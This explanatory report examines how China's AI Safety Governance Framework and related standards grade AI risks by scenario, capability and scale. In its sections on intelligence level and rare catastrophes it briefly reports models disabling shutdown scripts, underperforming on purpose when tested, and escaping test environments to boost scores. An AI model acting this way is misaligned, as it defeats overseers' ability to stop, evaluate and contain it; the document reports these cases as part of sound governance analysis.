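# How China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 Grades AI Risks

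## What the framework is and why it began to grade risks

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a technical guidance document on AI risks and how to reduce them. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released it in Chinese and English on 15 September 2025. It contains governance principles, a long list of risks, technical countermeasures, broader policy measures, and safety guidelines for people who build, run and use AI systems. It also contains a scheme for ranking AI risks by seriousness, so that stronger safeguards go where the risk is greater. The first version, from September 2024, had this scheme only in outline.

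### Who wrote it and what force it has

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's regulator for the internet, data and AI, guided the drafting of the framework. According to the CAC's announcement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write it. The text is a TC260 technical document. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, note that both TC260 and CNCERT/CC sit under the CAC. They also found universities, research labs and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, in the acknowledgments, so firms that would have to apply the guidance had some hand in writing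 it.

The framework is not law, so a company does not break any rule just by disregarding it. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among non-binding guidance for policymakers and organisations. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, discussed the framework's third version in an interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He accepted that the document is not mandatory but called it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against.

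The framework is guidance, even though it covers risks as serious as weapons of mass destruction, partly because China has no general AI law to put the grades in. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), a paper on course design that also surveys regulation, describes a patchwork of Chinese rules for particular areas. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft national AI law. The 2025 plan dropped the explicit reference, and many observers concluded that China had paused the project. Geopolitechs sees similar caution at the CAC, which has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates of the framework.

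The framework seems to be written mostly for Chinese readers. Sheehan and Singer read it mainly as a roadmap for China's ministries, standards bodies and developers. They point out that it was released during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. TC260 did publish an official English translation, however, and the first version invoked international consensus.

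### Kinds of risk and degrees of risk

Chinese policy documents usually write classification and grading together, as 分类分级, and English readers can easily mistake them for the same thing. Classification (分类) sorts risks or applications by kind, while grading (分级) ranks them by seriousness.

A hospital emergency department both classifies and grades its patients. Reception staff classify them by type of injury, sending burns to one team and broken wrists to another. The triage nurse grades them by urgency, so someone with burns over half the body goes in at once and someone with a scalded thumb waits. These two patients are in the same class but at opposite ends of the scale, while the patient with the scalded thumb may well share a grade with someone in a different class, such as a patient with a mild ankle sprain.

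The same is true of AI. A chatbot that invents a fact poses the same kind of risk whether the subject is a film or a patient's drug allergy, but the error about the allergy is more serious. A list of the kinds of risk, even a complete one, isn't enough for a hospital or regulator to decide how much precaution to take.

Framework 2.0 classifies risks into three families:

- Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, such as a model that produces false statements or an algorithm whose reasoning nobody can trace.
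- Application risks arise when people put AI to use, whether they use it carelessly or turn it to harm, for instance by making deepfakes.
- Derivative risks are the wider effects on society and the environment as AI spreads.

The last family is the broadest. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a report for *China Daily*, Jiang (2025) quotes examples ranging from falling demand for labour and pressure on electricity, land and water to the possibility of AI one day competing with humans for control.

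Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in the document and ask how the Communist Party ranks them. The list doesn't show this, since it includes both job losses and missile knowledge without weighing them against each other. Control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer expect that emphasis to last.

### From a 2023 proposal to a scheme of grades

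China called for grading AI risks before the framework existed. On 18 October 2023, the CAC published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles addressed to all countries. The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and, in the same sentence, recommends "tiered and category-based management". The Chinese phrase for the latter is 分类分级管理 (management by classification and grading), as quoted in an article on AI in schools, *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系* (郭 and 冯, 2026). Both ideas were therefore in the Initiative, although the English text doesn't use the words "classification" or "grading". However, the Initiative didn't set out any risk levels or criteria for assigning them.

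At TC260's standards week, held from 1 to 4 November 2023, Gao Lin, then head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for developing standards. This account comes from SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for European bodies.

Framework 1.0 followed on 9 September 2024. Its stated purpose, in the opening paragraph, is to implement the Initiative. The grading provisions are in section 5.1 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), whose heading repeats the Initiative's phrase about tiered and category-based management. In that section, TC260 proposed classifying and grading AI systems by their features, functions and application scenarios, and setting up testing and assessment according to risk level. It also proposed requirements for specific users and scenarios to prevent abuse.

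The most concrete proposal in section 5.1 was to register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and systems in specific industries. It would also require evidence that these systems could maintain safety protection from design through maintenance. But TC260 did not give a figure for the threshold or say how many risk levels there would be, and it did not name the industries in that section. A developer reading section 5.1 in 2024 could learn that grades were coming, but not which grade its system would get.

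In Framework 1.0, TC260 also asked users in key areas, such as government departments and critical information infrastructure, to carry out "risk assessments and grading" when they apply AI, but these users had no common scale for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* states that the first version introduced only the concept of grading AI systems, which is a fair description of section 5.1 but slightly too strong for the whole document.

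According to *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, a Chinese law article, the idea of graded governance had begun to take shape in China, but concrete rules had not yet been designed. This seems about right as a description of Framework 1.0.

Accounts of the first version also disagree about how many families of risk it has. Geopolitechs attributes three to it, including derivative risks. The contents page and body text have only two, "AI's inherent safety risks" and "Safety risks in AI applications". SESEC and Wen also describe two, and Jiang reports that the derivative category first appeared in 2.0. The mistake is understandable, because Framework 1.0 already had entries on some of this material, such as disruption of the traditional social order and AI becoming uncontrollable, but TC260 filed them under ethical risks, inside the application family. Other examples that Geopolitechs gives, such as the electricity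 use of data centres, are not in the 2024 list.

In Framework 2.0, TC260 moved the large social risks into their own category and expanded its coverage of them. It also added a scheme that grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on three factors: application scenario, level of intelligence and application scale.

According to Jiang, the preface to 2.0 attributes the update to breakthroughs in AI that had been "beyond expectation". The two it names are high-performance reasoning models, which made AI much more capable, and efficient lightweight models that anyone could download, which made it much easier to deploy. Both developments strengthen the case for grading. Once a capable model is cheap to run, it can be used in both a homework app and a power company's control room, and a single set of precautions will be excessive in one or inadequate in the other. SESEC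 similarly describes the purpose of the grades as making safety measures more targeted.

How far the new scheme goes is debatable. Geopolitechs calls the first version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual". Sheehan and Singer find the grading part "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and they stress that it is meant for regulators in each sector to adopt and adapt. The CAC's announcement supports their reading, since it refers to "exploring risk grading methods", which is how a regulator describes work in progress. "Instruction manual" better describes the safety guidelines, which TC260 arranged by type of actor in 1.0 and rewrote for each stage of an AI system's life in 2.0.

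### Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of that year's Cybersecurity Week. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), again describes a drafting process guided by the CAC and involving specialist institutions, research institutes and companies. It presents 3.0 as continuing the same basic approach of classifying risks, addressing them with technical measures, and adding broader governance.

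Much of the new material concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps risk grading. Its contents page lists an appendix titled "The grading principles for AI safety risks", and its principle on risk-oriented governance names the same three factors as 2.0. The principle also sets out that the risk is graded first and the measures are then matched to it.

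Version 2.0 also keeps the three families of risk, though the English translation can obscure this. The contents page translates the single Chinese term 衍生 as "secondary" safety risks in one heading and "derivative" safety risks in another. Anyone comparing versions can check the Chinese to see whether TC260 has changed a category or only the translation differs.

Framework 1.0 groups risks into two broad categories and includes a plan to grade AI systems. Framework 2.0 introduced five risk levels, and 3.0 is the current version. A statement about "the framework" should therefore specify the version.

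### Flexible grades or tiers in law

TC260 has chosen a flexible way to grade AI risks. Several factors together determine a risk's level, and each sector's regulator adapts the scheme to its own field. The measures for each level are recommendations unless another rule makes them binding.

郭 and 冯 illustrate how one sector could adapt, proposing a system for classifying and grading AI in primary and secondary schools. Its risk thresholds and entry standards vary by setting, and it runs on a continuous loop of monitoring, warning, response and revision. They argue for this flexibility by citing the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators who act too early or too strictly may stifle a technology before anyone understands it, while those who wait may find the risks much harder and more expensive to control. Grades that a sector can revise are meant to offer a middle course.

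The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, writes risk tiers into law and attaches duties to them. *AI Governance in Higher Education* points out that the Act explicitly defines a "high-risk" category, while Chinese regulations did not use the term as of 2025. *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* praises the Act for making compliance duties and liability rise with the risk, and recommends that China borrow from it. The article proposes a dedicated AI law that would grade systems in proportion to their risk and set the duties for each grade, with exemptions for companies that test new products in a regulatory sandbox.

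Both positions therefore have supporters within China. *AI Governance in Higher Education* cites the scholar Ding for the opposite view, argued in 2024, that the country should keep its adaptive, context-specific approach. Under flexible grading, a developer may have to wait for its sector's regulator to say how serious its product's risks are, or judge for itself. Legal tiers would let it look up the product in the statute, but only if legislators had described that product in advance.

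## How a risk level is decided

TC260's Framework 2.0 names three factors and five levels for grading AI risks. In July 2026, the committee turned this scheme into a procedure in a draft national standard. The two documents differ in places, most visibly on whether the number of people using a system matters.

### The three factors

The application scenario is the sector and setting in which people use an AI system. The same mistake does more damage in some scenarios than in others, as when a chatbot is wrong about a drug allergy rather than a film. In Framework 3.0, TC260 names industrial production, surgery and transport as settings where a model's false outputs can lead to injury. A scenario can also lower the risk, for example where a person checks every output or can easily undo a mistake.

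The level of intelligence covers how capable a system is and how far it acts on its own. A more capable system can do more harm if it goes wrong or someone misuses it, and a more autonomous one gives people fewer chances to step in. Some dangers appear only in fairly advanced systems. In 3.0, TC260 describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and models that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. However, more capability doesn't always mean more risk, because a more capable model may also make fewer ordinary errors, such as inventing drug doses.

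Application scale is how widely people use the system. The more users it has, the more people a single fault reaches, often all at once. Sheehan and Singer report that 2.0 warns that defects in open-source models can spread and grow as other developers build on them. A model with few direct users may therefore still have a large scale, because it may be built into thousands of products. SESEC's summary of 2.0 doesn't give a unit for scale, which an assessor could measure by users, decisions or products built on the model.

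A system can easily rate high on one factor and low on another. A surgical robot used in a single hospital, for example, rates high on scenario and low on scale, while the ratings are reversed for a photo filter with a hundred million users.

### The five levels

SESEC lists the risk levels in Framework 2.0 as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Its summary does not define these levels or give numerical thresholds or a rule for combining the three factors.

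The risk level depends heavily on how an assessor combines the factors. If the assessor averages them, the surgical robot ends up near the middle because its scale is small. If the level is set by the worst factor alone, both the robot and the photo filter end up near the top. Each sector's regulator is meant to adapt the scheme, so a health regulator could give most weight to the scenario and a broadcasting regulator to scale. A "considerable" risk in one sector might then be less serious than a "considerable" risk in another.

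Framework 2.0 grades each risk, whereas 1.0 graded the system as a whole. One system usually carries several risks. A hospital chatbot, for example, might leak records, give bad advice and go offline at a busy moment, and these risks could have three different levels. A company that wants a single level for its product still needs a way to derive it from the levels of the individual risks.

### The draft grading standard

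TC260 moved quickly to fill in the method. Ten days after it released 2.0, according to Sheehan and Singer, it called for organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risks. The draft came out on 15 July 2026. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a method for developers and operators to apply to their own AI applications. It works roughly like this:

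1. The company classifies the application by its scenario (such as finance, healthcare or education), its task (such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control) and its intelligence capability, meaning how capable and autonomous it is.
2. The classification points to the types of risk that the application carries. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.
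3. The company assesses how likely the risks are and how severe their effects would be, and grades them on a five-level scale.
4. The highest and strictest applicable level becomes the level of the whole application.

China Briefing translates the levels as low, general, relatively serious, major and extraordinarily major. They appear to be the same five as in 2.0.

The highest-level rule stops a company from hiding one serious risk among many mild ones. An application with nine low risks and one major risk would average close to low, but it counts as major under the draft. However, a single pessimistic estimate can determine the application's level. The rule also gives a company that grades itself a reason to argue for a lower level for its worst risk, or to leave that risk off the list.

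Outside checks could help with this. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft 3.0, describes an assessment system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. He was talking about safety assessment in general, but the same arrangement would let outsiders challenge a company's low risk grade.

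### What changed from Framework 2.0

Likelihood is half of the grading step in the draft, but it is not one of the three factors in 2.0. TC260 has moved scenario and intelligence into classification, where they help identify the risks instead of setting the grade directly. The draft also adds the application's task as a new heading. Its highest-level rule combines the separate risks into one overall level, a step missing from SESEC's account of 2.0.

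The draft's dimensions, as China Briefing reports them, do not include application scale. Scale could still affect the grade through severity, depending on how an assessor understands that term. If severity means total harm, a fault that harms a million people is worse than one that harms ten, and scale will often decide the grade. If it means the harm to each person affected, a tool with fifty users and a tool with fifty million get the same grade.

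TC260 doesn't seem to have dropped scale as a factor, since it kept all three factors in Framework 3.0, two months after the draft standard. The Chinese text ends the list with 等, which usually leaves a list open, so a regulator could probably add likelihood or another relevant factor. According to 央广网, 3.0 puts more emphasis than earlier versions on grading risks and matching measures to the grade. Unless TC260 adds scale to the final standard, companies will have a grading procedure that omits one of the framework's factors.

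The deadline for commenting on the draft is unclear. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on National Standard* both give it as 13 September 2027. China Briefing takes the unusually long period of fourteen months as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry. However, the year may be a mistake for 2026, which would make the consultation exactly sixty days long and mean that it has already closed. Companies that still want to comment can check the date in TC260's own notice.

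### An illustration: screening CVs

Suppose a firm with thirty employees buys a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. A manager looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview. Later, a national recruitment platform adopts the same tool and sets it to reject low-ranked applicants automatically. Neither TC260 nor China Briefing discusses this example.

Under the factors in 2.0, the risk should be higher on the platform. The scenario is recruitment in both cases, but the scale is far larger on the platform. The model is the same, though it now acts without a person, so the level of intelligence also rises if that factor includes autonomy. The factors alone don't show whether the risk has gone from low to moderate or from considerable to extremely serious.

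The draft takes an assessor further:

| Step in the draft | Small firm | National platform | What the assessor must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Recruitment | Recruitment | How sensitive recruitment is |
| Task | Decision support | Automatic rejection | Whether rejection counts as "autonomous control" |
| Intelligence capability | A manager decides | The tool acts alone | How much the extra autonomy matters |
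| Likelihood | Few decisions to learn from | Many decisions to test | What counts as good evidence |
| Severity | Dozens of applicants | Perhaps millions | Whether to count harm per person or in total |
| Overall level | Highest level among the risks | Highest level among the risks | Nothing, once each risk has a level |

Even the tool's task can be hard to classify. If the manager at the small firm reads only the five CVs that the tool ranks highest out of forty, the tool has in effect rejected the other thirty-five. An assessor who relies on the product description will call this decision support, but may disagree after watching how the manager uses the tool.

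Severity is even harder to judge. One assessor might call a missed interview a minor harm because the applicant can try another employer. Another might point out that on a national platform the next employer uses the same filter, so an applicant whom the tool marks down unfairly will be marked down repeatedly. Both assessments are consistent with the draft. If the first assessor rates the risk of discrimination as moderate and the second rates it as major, and every other risk is lower, their final grades will differ in the same way, because the highest-level rule makes the highest individual risk level the final grade.

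A sector guide could settle some of these questions in advance. According to China Briefing, TC260 called in July 2026 for participants to draft guides on AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting, but not in recruitment.

### What a scoring matrix adds

Some of the judgement can be expressed in numbers. 贾, 张, 陈 and colleagues (2026) built a method for grading the risks of language models, described in *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, a paper in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The method is separate from TC260's scheme and grades risks as low, medium or high. They developed it alongside a collection of 523 cases from 2021 to 2024, which they sorted into 28 types of risk.

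The method adapts DREAD, a checklist from software security. An assessor scores each risk from 1 to 9 on damage, reproducibility (how reliably the problem recurs), exploitability (how easily someone can trigger it), affected users and discoverability (how easily someone can notice it). Two formulas combine the scores:

- Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- Probability = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

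To set the weights, experts compared the dimensions in pairs and rated how much more important one was than the other. The assessor then looks up the two results in a matrix to find the risk level.

Jia and colleagues demonstrate this on a search engine's chatbot. Researchers had asked it ten questions about each of the 50 most commonly prescribed drugs. Only 54% of the 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious harm or death. The scores for damage and affected users were both 9, which gives an impact of 9. The scores were 7 for reproducibility, 8 for exploitability and 6 for discoverability, which gives a probability of 2.8 + 3.2 + 1.2 = 7.2. In the matrix, this combination is a high risk.

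Choosing the 9 and the 6 still takes judgement, but with the scores written down, people can see where they disagree and how much it matters. An assessor who scored the damage at 6 would get an impact of 7.2 instead of 9, and the assessors could then argue about that one score.

Scale also makes up 40% of impact in the formula. In an invented example, an assessor scores the damage from an unfair CV screen at 6, and affected users at 2 for the small firm and 9 for the platform. Impact is then 4.4 for the small firm and 7.2 for the platform, a difference due only to scale. But 贾 and colleagues also apply a simpler rule to bias. They rate any systematic bias in handing out key resources, such as credit or justice, as high risk, and they name hiring as a setting where high-risk bias may occur. Under that rule, the small firm's tool could also reach their highest risk level.

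The way the method scores discoverability looks wrong for this kind of risk. Higher discoverability raises the probability score, which makes sense when the danger is an attacker looking for a weakness. But for a patient reading about a drug, an error that is hard to notice is more dangerous, and the method gives it a lower score. If the chatbot's errors were almost impossible to spot and discoverability fell from 6 to 1, the probability score would drop from 7.2 to 6.2. In discussing false outputs, 贾 and colleagues treat low discoverability as increasing the impact, but their formula for impact leaves it out.

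### Rare catastrophes

Any method that combines likelihood with severity has difficulty ranking events that are very unlikely but very bad. A November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, illustrates this. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which are fairly mild but common. Humans losing control of a very advanced AI gets only medium-to-low priority despite its very high severity, because it is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature.

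One argument for this ranking is that regulators have limited time and data leaks are already happening. CAICT also took loss of control seriously enough to call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But likelihood and technological maturity overlap as criteria. Loss of control seems unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so the ranking partly counts that immaturity twice.

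The estimate of likelihood is also much weaker for loss of control than for familiar risks, because loss of control hasn't happened and there are no comparable counts to base a grade on. For a familiar risk, an assessor can use test results. For example, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts at one type of task.

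The highest-level rule in the draft grading standard probably wouldn't correct for this. Suppose an assessor multiplies severity by likelihood, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Loss of control gets 5 × 1 = 5, and a data leak gets 2 × 4 = 8. The rule then picks the higher result, which is the data leak. It prevents a serious grade from disappearing into an average, but by the time it applies, the low likelihood has already pulled the grade for loss of control down. (The numbers are again invented, and China Briefing doesn't report that the draft uses multiplication.)

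TC260 could deal with the problem in the grading step by setting a minimum level for any risk whose worst outcome is catastrophic. The minimum would need a condition, such as how capable the system is and what it can do without human approval. Otherwise it could apply to almost any use of an advanced model, even a CV screener, because someone can imagine a route from there to catastrophe, and a minimum that covers everything is not much use. Such a condition would be close to the level of intelligence in 2.0, which can raise a grade without anyone estimating the odds of a disaster.

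贾 and colleagues exclude catastrophes from their matrix and leave specialists to assess each case in context. They use only three levels partly because, they say, language models still run in controlled environments and behave predictably. Their cases end in December 2024. TC260 reports in Framework 3.0, from September 2026, that models have since escaped test environments and broken into real outside systems to improve their scores.

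## What a higher level is meant to require

Graded governance means that safeguards and oversight increase with the risk level. Framework 2.0 seems to leave the requirements for each level to sector regulators and later standards, but a hypothetical bank shows how they might differ. If the bank uses an AI system to tell customers when its branches open, and that is a low risk, it might test the system once before launch and correct errors as customers report them. If it uses another to approve loans, and that is a major risk, it might need an outside test, a loan officer who can overrule the system, a log of every decision and a plan for switching it off.

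### Measures without a list for each level

None of the main English accounts of Framework 2.0 reports that TC260 assigned the framework's safety measures to the five levels. SESEC lists the levels without mentioning any duty that begins at "considerable" or "major". Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in the safety guidelines, sorted by stage of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to roll back to an earlier version, companies deploying a system should check third-party tools for vulnerabilities, and operators should keep logs and watermark outputs.

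TC260 also pairs technical countermeasures with particular risks, as Sheehan and Singer describe. To keep a model from spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, developers should exclude sensitive data in those fields from training. Other countermeasures are much vaguer. For flaws that spread from open-source models, TC260 says only that assessment "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Grading could make this more precise if a regulator specified how much assessment each grade of risk needs.

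The same gap affects testing. TC260 recommends an "AI safety assessment system" in 2.0, but Sheehan and Singer warn that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China and elsewhere. A year later, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the central cyberspace office's data and technology centre, told state media that routine professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网. Regulators can't sensibly make a test compulsory for major risks until it can be run reliably.

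In Framework 1.0, TC260 proposed registering some powerful systems, but the accounts of 2.0 don't mention registration at any particular level. Chinese AI companies currently register under separate rules.

TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" so that people can stop a system in extreme situations. It also wants human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. These measures address the danger of losing control of AI, and people use them in an emergency, whatever the system's grade. But engineers have to build the means to stop a system before an emergency, and a risk level would be a reasonable basis for deciding which systems need it.

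In the opening principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 favours regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products and correct mistakes under controlled conditions. It also calls for prompt action on risks to the public's lawful rights, national security or human survival. These two approaches suggest how the lowest and highest risk levels might be handled, though TC260 doesn't link either to a named level there. The appendix on grading is only three pages long in the Chinese text, compared with nine for the appendix on AI agents, so it has little room for detailed duties in each sector.

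### Who has to act

In 3.0, TC260 calls for separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and the organisations or people using the systems. 央广网 reports that government departments are to focus on rules, standards and monitoring, while companies carry the main responsibility and build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal. Industry bodies have a supporting role. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested they publish case studies, pass on incident reports and write group standards, some of which could later become industry or national standards.

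The duties are harder to divide when several companies contribute to one product. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that a small firm built on a free, downloadable model. The model's developer may not know that any hospital uses it. The hospital knows how its doctors use the tool but can't retrain the model. If the tool counts as a major risk, each of the three can carry out only some of the safeguards. According to China Briefing, the draft grading standard is for developers and operators of AI applications. That covers the firm and probably the hospital, but it may leave out the model's developer.

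### The threshold in binding law

China's main binding rules on chatbots and similar services are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The CAC and six other departments issued them two years before Framework 2.0. The measures call for "classified and graded" supervision in principle but do not set out risk levels. The authorities for each sector are to write suitable rules or guidelines.

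Generative AI services must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that they could influence what the public thinks or move people to act together. This duty depends on that single threshold, not on the service's risk level.

The threshold overlaps with application scale, because a service with many users can usually influence more people. But it can miss serious risks unrelated to public opinion. The measures don't cover organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would exclude a tool used only by a hospital's own doctors, even if its mistakes could kill a patient. The provider of a general chatbot for the public would normally have to file, even if most people used it for low-risk tasks. This fits Sheehan and Singer's observation that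 control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules.

China Briefing reports that the CAC had registered more than 700 generative AI models by the end of 2025 and added another 48 services in March 2026. Filings under all of China's algorithm registration rules have passed 6,000.

No binding national rule appears to use the five levels so far. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, legislators added an article on AI that promises better risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the article creates no new obligations for developers. Rules on online information that may harm minors took effect on 1 March 2026 and are binding on AI companies. As 郭 and 冯 explain, providers of generative AI and recommendation algorithms must set up safety management and technical safeguards, and must not push such information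 to minors. However, the rules classify the information by kind, and the duty that 郭 and 冯 quote doesn't depend on a risk level.

### Sector documents

After quickly calling for drafters of the grading standard, TC260 added guidance in 2026 on how companies should use AI safely. China Briefing lists a practice guide on general principles in January and a companion guide on ethics in May. Calls for documents on finance, healthcare and broadcasting followed in July.

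The sector work may extend beyond the three sectors that China Briefing names. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026), a post from a self-published news account, reports that TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai on 18 July, discussed six sector documents and voted on moving them all to public comment. The additional sectors are education, emergency management and government services. These are guiding technical documents, so they would not be mandatory in themselves.

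Neither account mentions whether the sector documents use the five levels. If each one has its own scale, a company that sells the same model to banks and hospitals may have to grade it twice. A shared scale would make the results easier to compare, though "major" would still need a different explanation in each sector, because a hospital can't reverse a fatal dose the way a bank can usually refund a wrong payment.

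The working group also discussed a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents. It could give risk levels legal force if TC260 includes them, but the post doesn't mention grading in connection with this standard.

Much work is left, for example in schools. 郭 and 冯 complained in July 2026 that standards were missing and supervision had gaps, even though AI had spread into teaching, assessment and school management. They consider it urgent to turn general principles into usable rules.

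### An industry standard with four levels

Another part of the government, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, approved its own grading scheme in July 2026. The scheme, industry standard YD/T 7173-2026, has been in force since 1 November. CAICT, the ministry's think tank, wrote it with 22 universities, research institutes and technology companies. The T in the number marks it as a recommended standard, so not every company has to follow it.

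*推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026) describes a process in which organisations that develop or apply AI identify their risks from a checklist and grade each one low, medium, high or severe according to its impact. A small financial loss or minor damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk. A risk is severe if it could halt critical business, leak key data or completely ruin the organisation's reputation.

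The standard also requires an organisation to classify risks it can't accept as "hidden dangers" (隐患) and rank them as general, moderate or major. This separates how serious a risk is from whether the organisation can accept it, a distinction that the five levels in Framework 2.0 don't make explicit. For example, an airline might accept a medium risk that its booking assistant gives clumsy answers, but not a medium risk that it leaks passport numbers.

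Under the standard, organisations' AI systems should also have ways to keep outputs in line with human values, labels or watermarks on generated content, and independent audits of how a model works and what it produces. 宋 doesn't link any of these measures to a particular level, so it's unclear from the article whether a severe risk calls for a stricter audit than a low one.

The examples of low and severe risks concern harm to organisations, including ones other than the organisation doing the grading. Harm to a person who loses a job offer because of a biased screening tool would not fit these examples well, unless the bias also damaged the employer. The standard doesn't ignore such harm, however, since fairness is one of its eight areas of risk control.

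宋 does not mention TC260's framework, and there is no obvious way to convert the four levels into its five. CAICT plans trials of its standard in finance and healthcare, and TC260 is also preparing documents for those sectors. A hospital could therefore have the same tool rated "high" risk under one scheme and "considerable" or "major" under the other.

### Incidents and unreleased models

TC260 also grades AI incidents after they happen, through emergency response guidelines released on 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0. AI Safety in China reports that the guidelines cover harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. A company assigns each incident one of four levels based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Level 1 is the most severe and includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. A mass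 leak of sensitive personal data is Level 2.

The grade has a clearer practical use after an incident. Once a company has classified the incident, it activates a response plan, contains the damage by suspending the service or retraining the model, and reports significant incidents to regulators. Afterwards it audits what went wrong. The company also has more evidence than someone grading a risk in advance, because it can count the leaked records instead of estimating how likely a leak is.

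Risk grades and incident grades can easily diverge. A low-risk shopping assistant might leak millions of addresses through an unexpected bug, while a high-risk medical system might run for years without an incident. Companies could use incident grades to check their risk grades and reconsider a "low" rating after a serious leak. However, the guidelines refer only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and don't address loss of control, so they would provide little evidence about the rarest and worst risks.

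DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, grades its own models before release. It published an internal policy on 3 December 2026 that covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy is mainly about whether to release a model's weights, the files that let anyone download and run it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers:

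| Tier | Capability in the relevant area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The model passes a safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below frontier models | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to frontier models | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, written records and approval by the committee |

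The committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams such as security, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. If an assessment finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model.

This policy is much closer to a list of duties for each level than anything in the published accounts of Framework 2.0. But Yicai Global doesn't connect the policy with the framework, and the policy's tiers depend on capability alone. Application scenario and scale are hard to assess in advance for a model that anyone can download.

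The tiers also depend on what other companies have released. If a rival publishes a stronger open model, an unreleased DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without changing. DeepSeek could reasonably argue that its release then adds little danger, because criminals could already download something better. But every developer could reason this way, so each release would make the next easier to justify, even if the open models were becoming dangerous.

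DeepSeek's policy also covers an area that the law largely does not regulate. In a *Science* article summarised by AI Safety in China, Chinese legal and industry experts, including one from DeepSeek, explain that China's AI rules focus on service providers and exempt research and the open release of models. They recommend more caution with the most advanced models.

### How much force the grading has

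Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn the framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with its comparable guidance. They had some precedent for this, since TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards four months after Framework 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) followed a similar path. TC260 released it as a technical document in February 2024. In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect that November. According to the note to the English translation, the standard's stricter measures may be hard to enforce fully because Chinese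 AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

Grading has moved at a similar speed so far. The draft grading standard appeared ten months after Framework 2.0, which supports Sheehan and Singer's expectation of quick follow-up work. But in December 2026 it is still a draft, and the method China Briefing describes ends with a grade. A company might learn from even a final version that its product is a major risk, but not what to do next. So Sheehan and Singer's description of the grading as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic" still seems fair.

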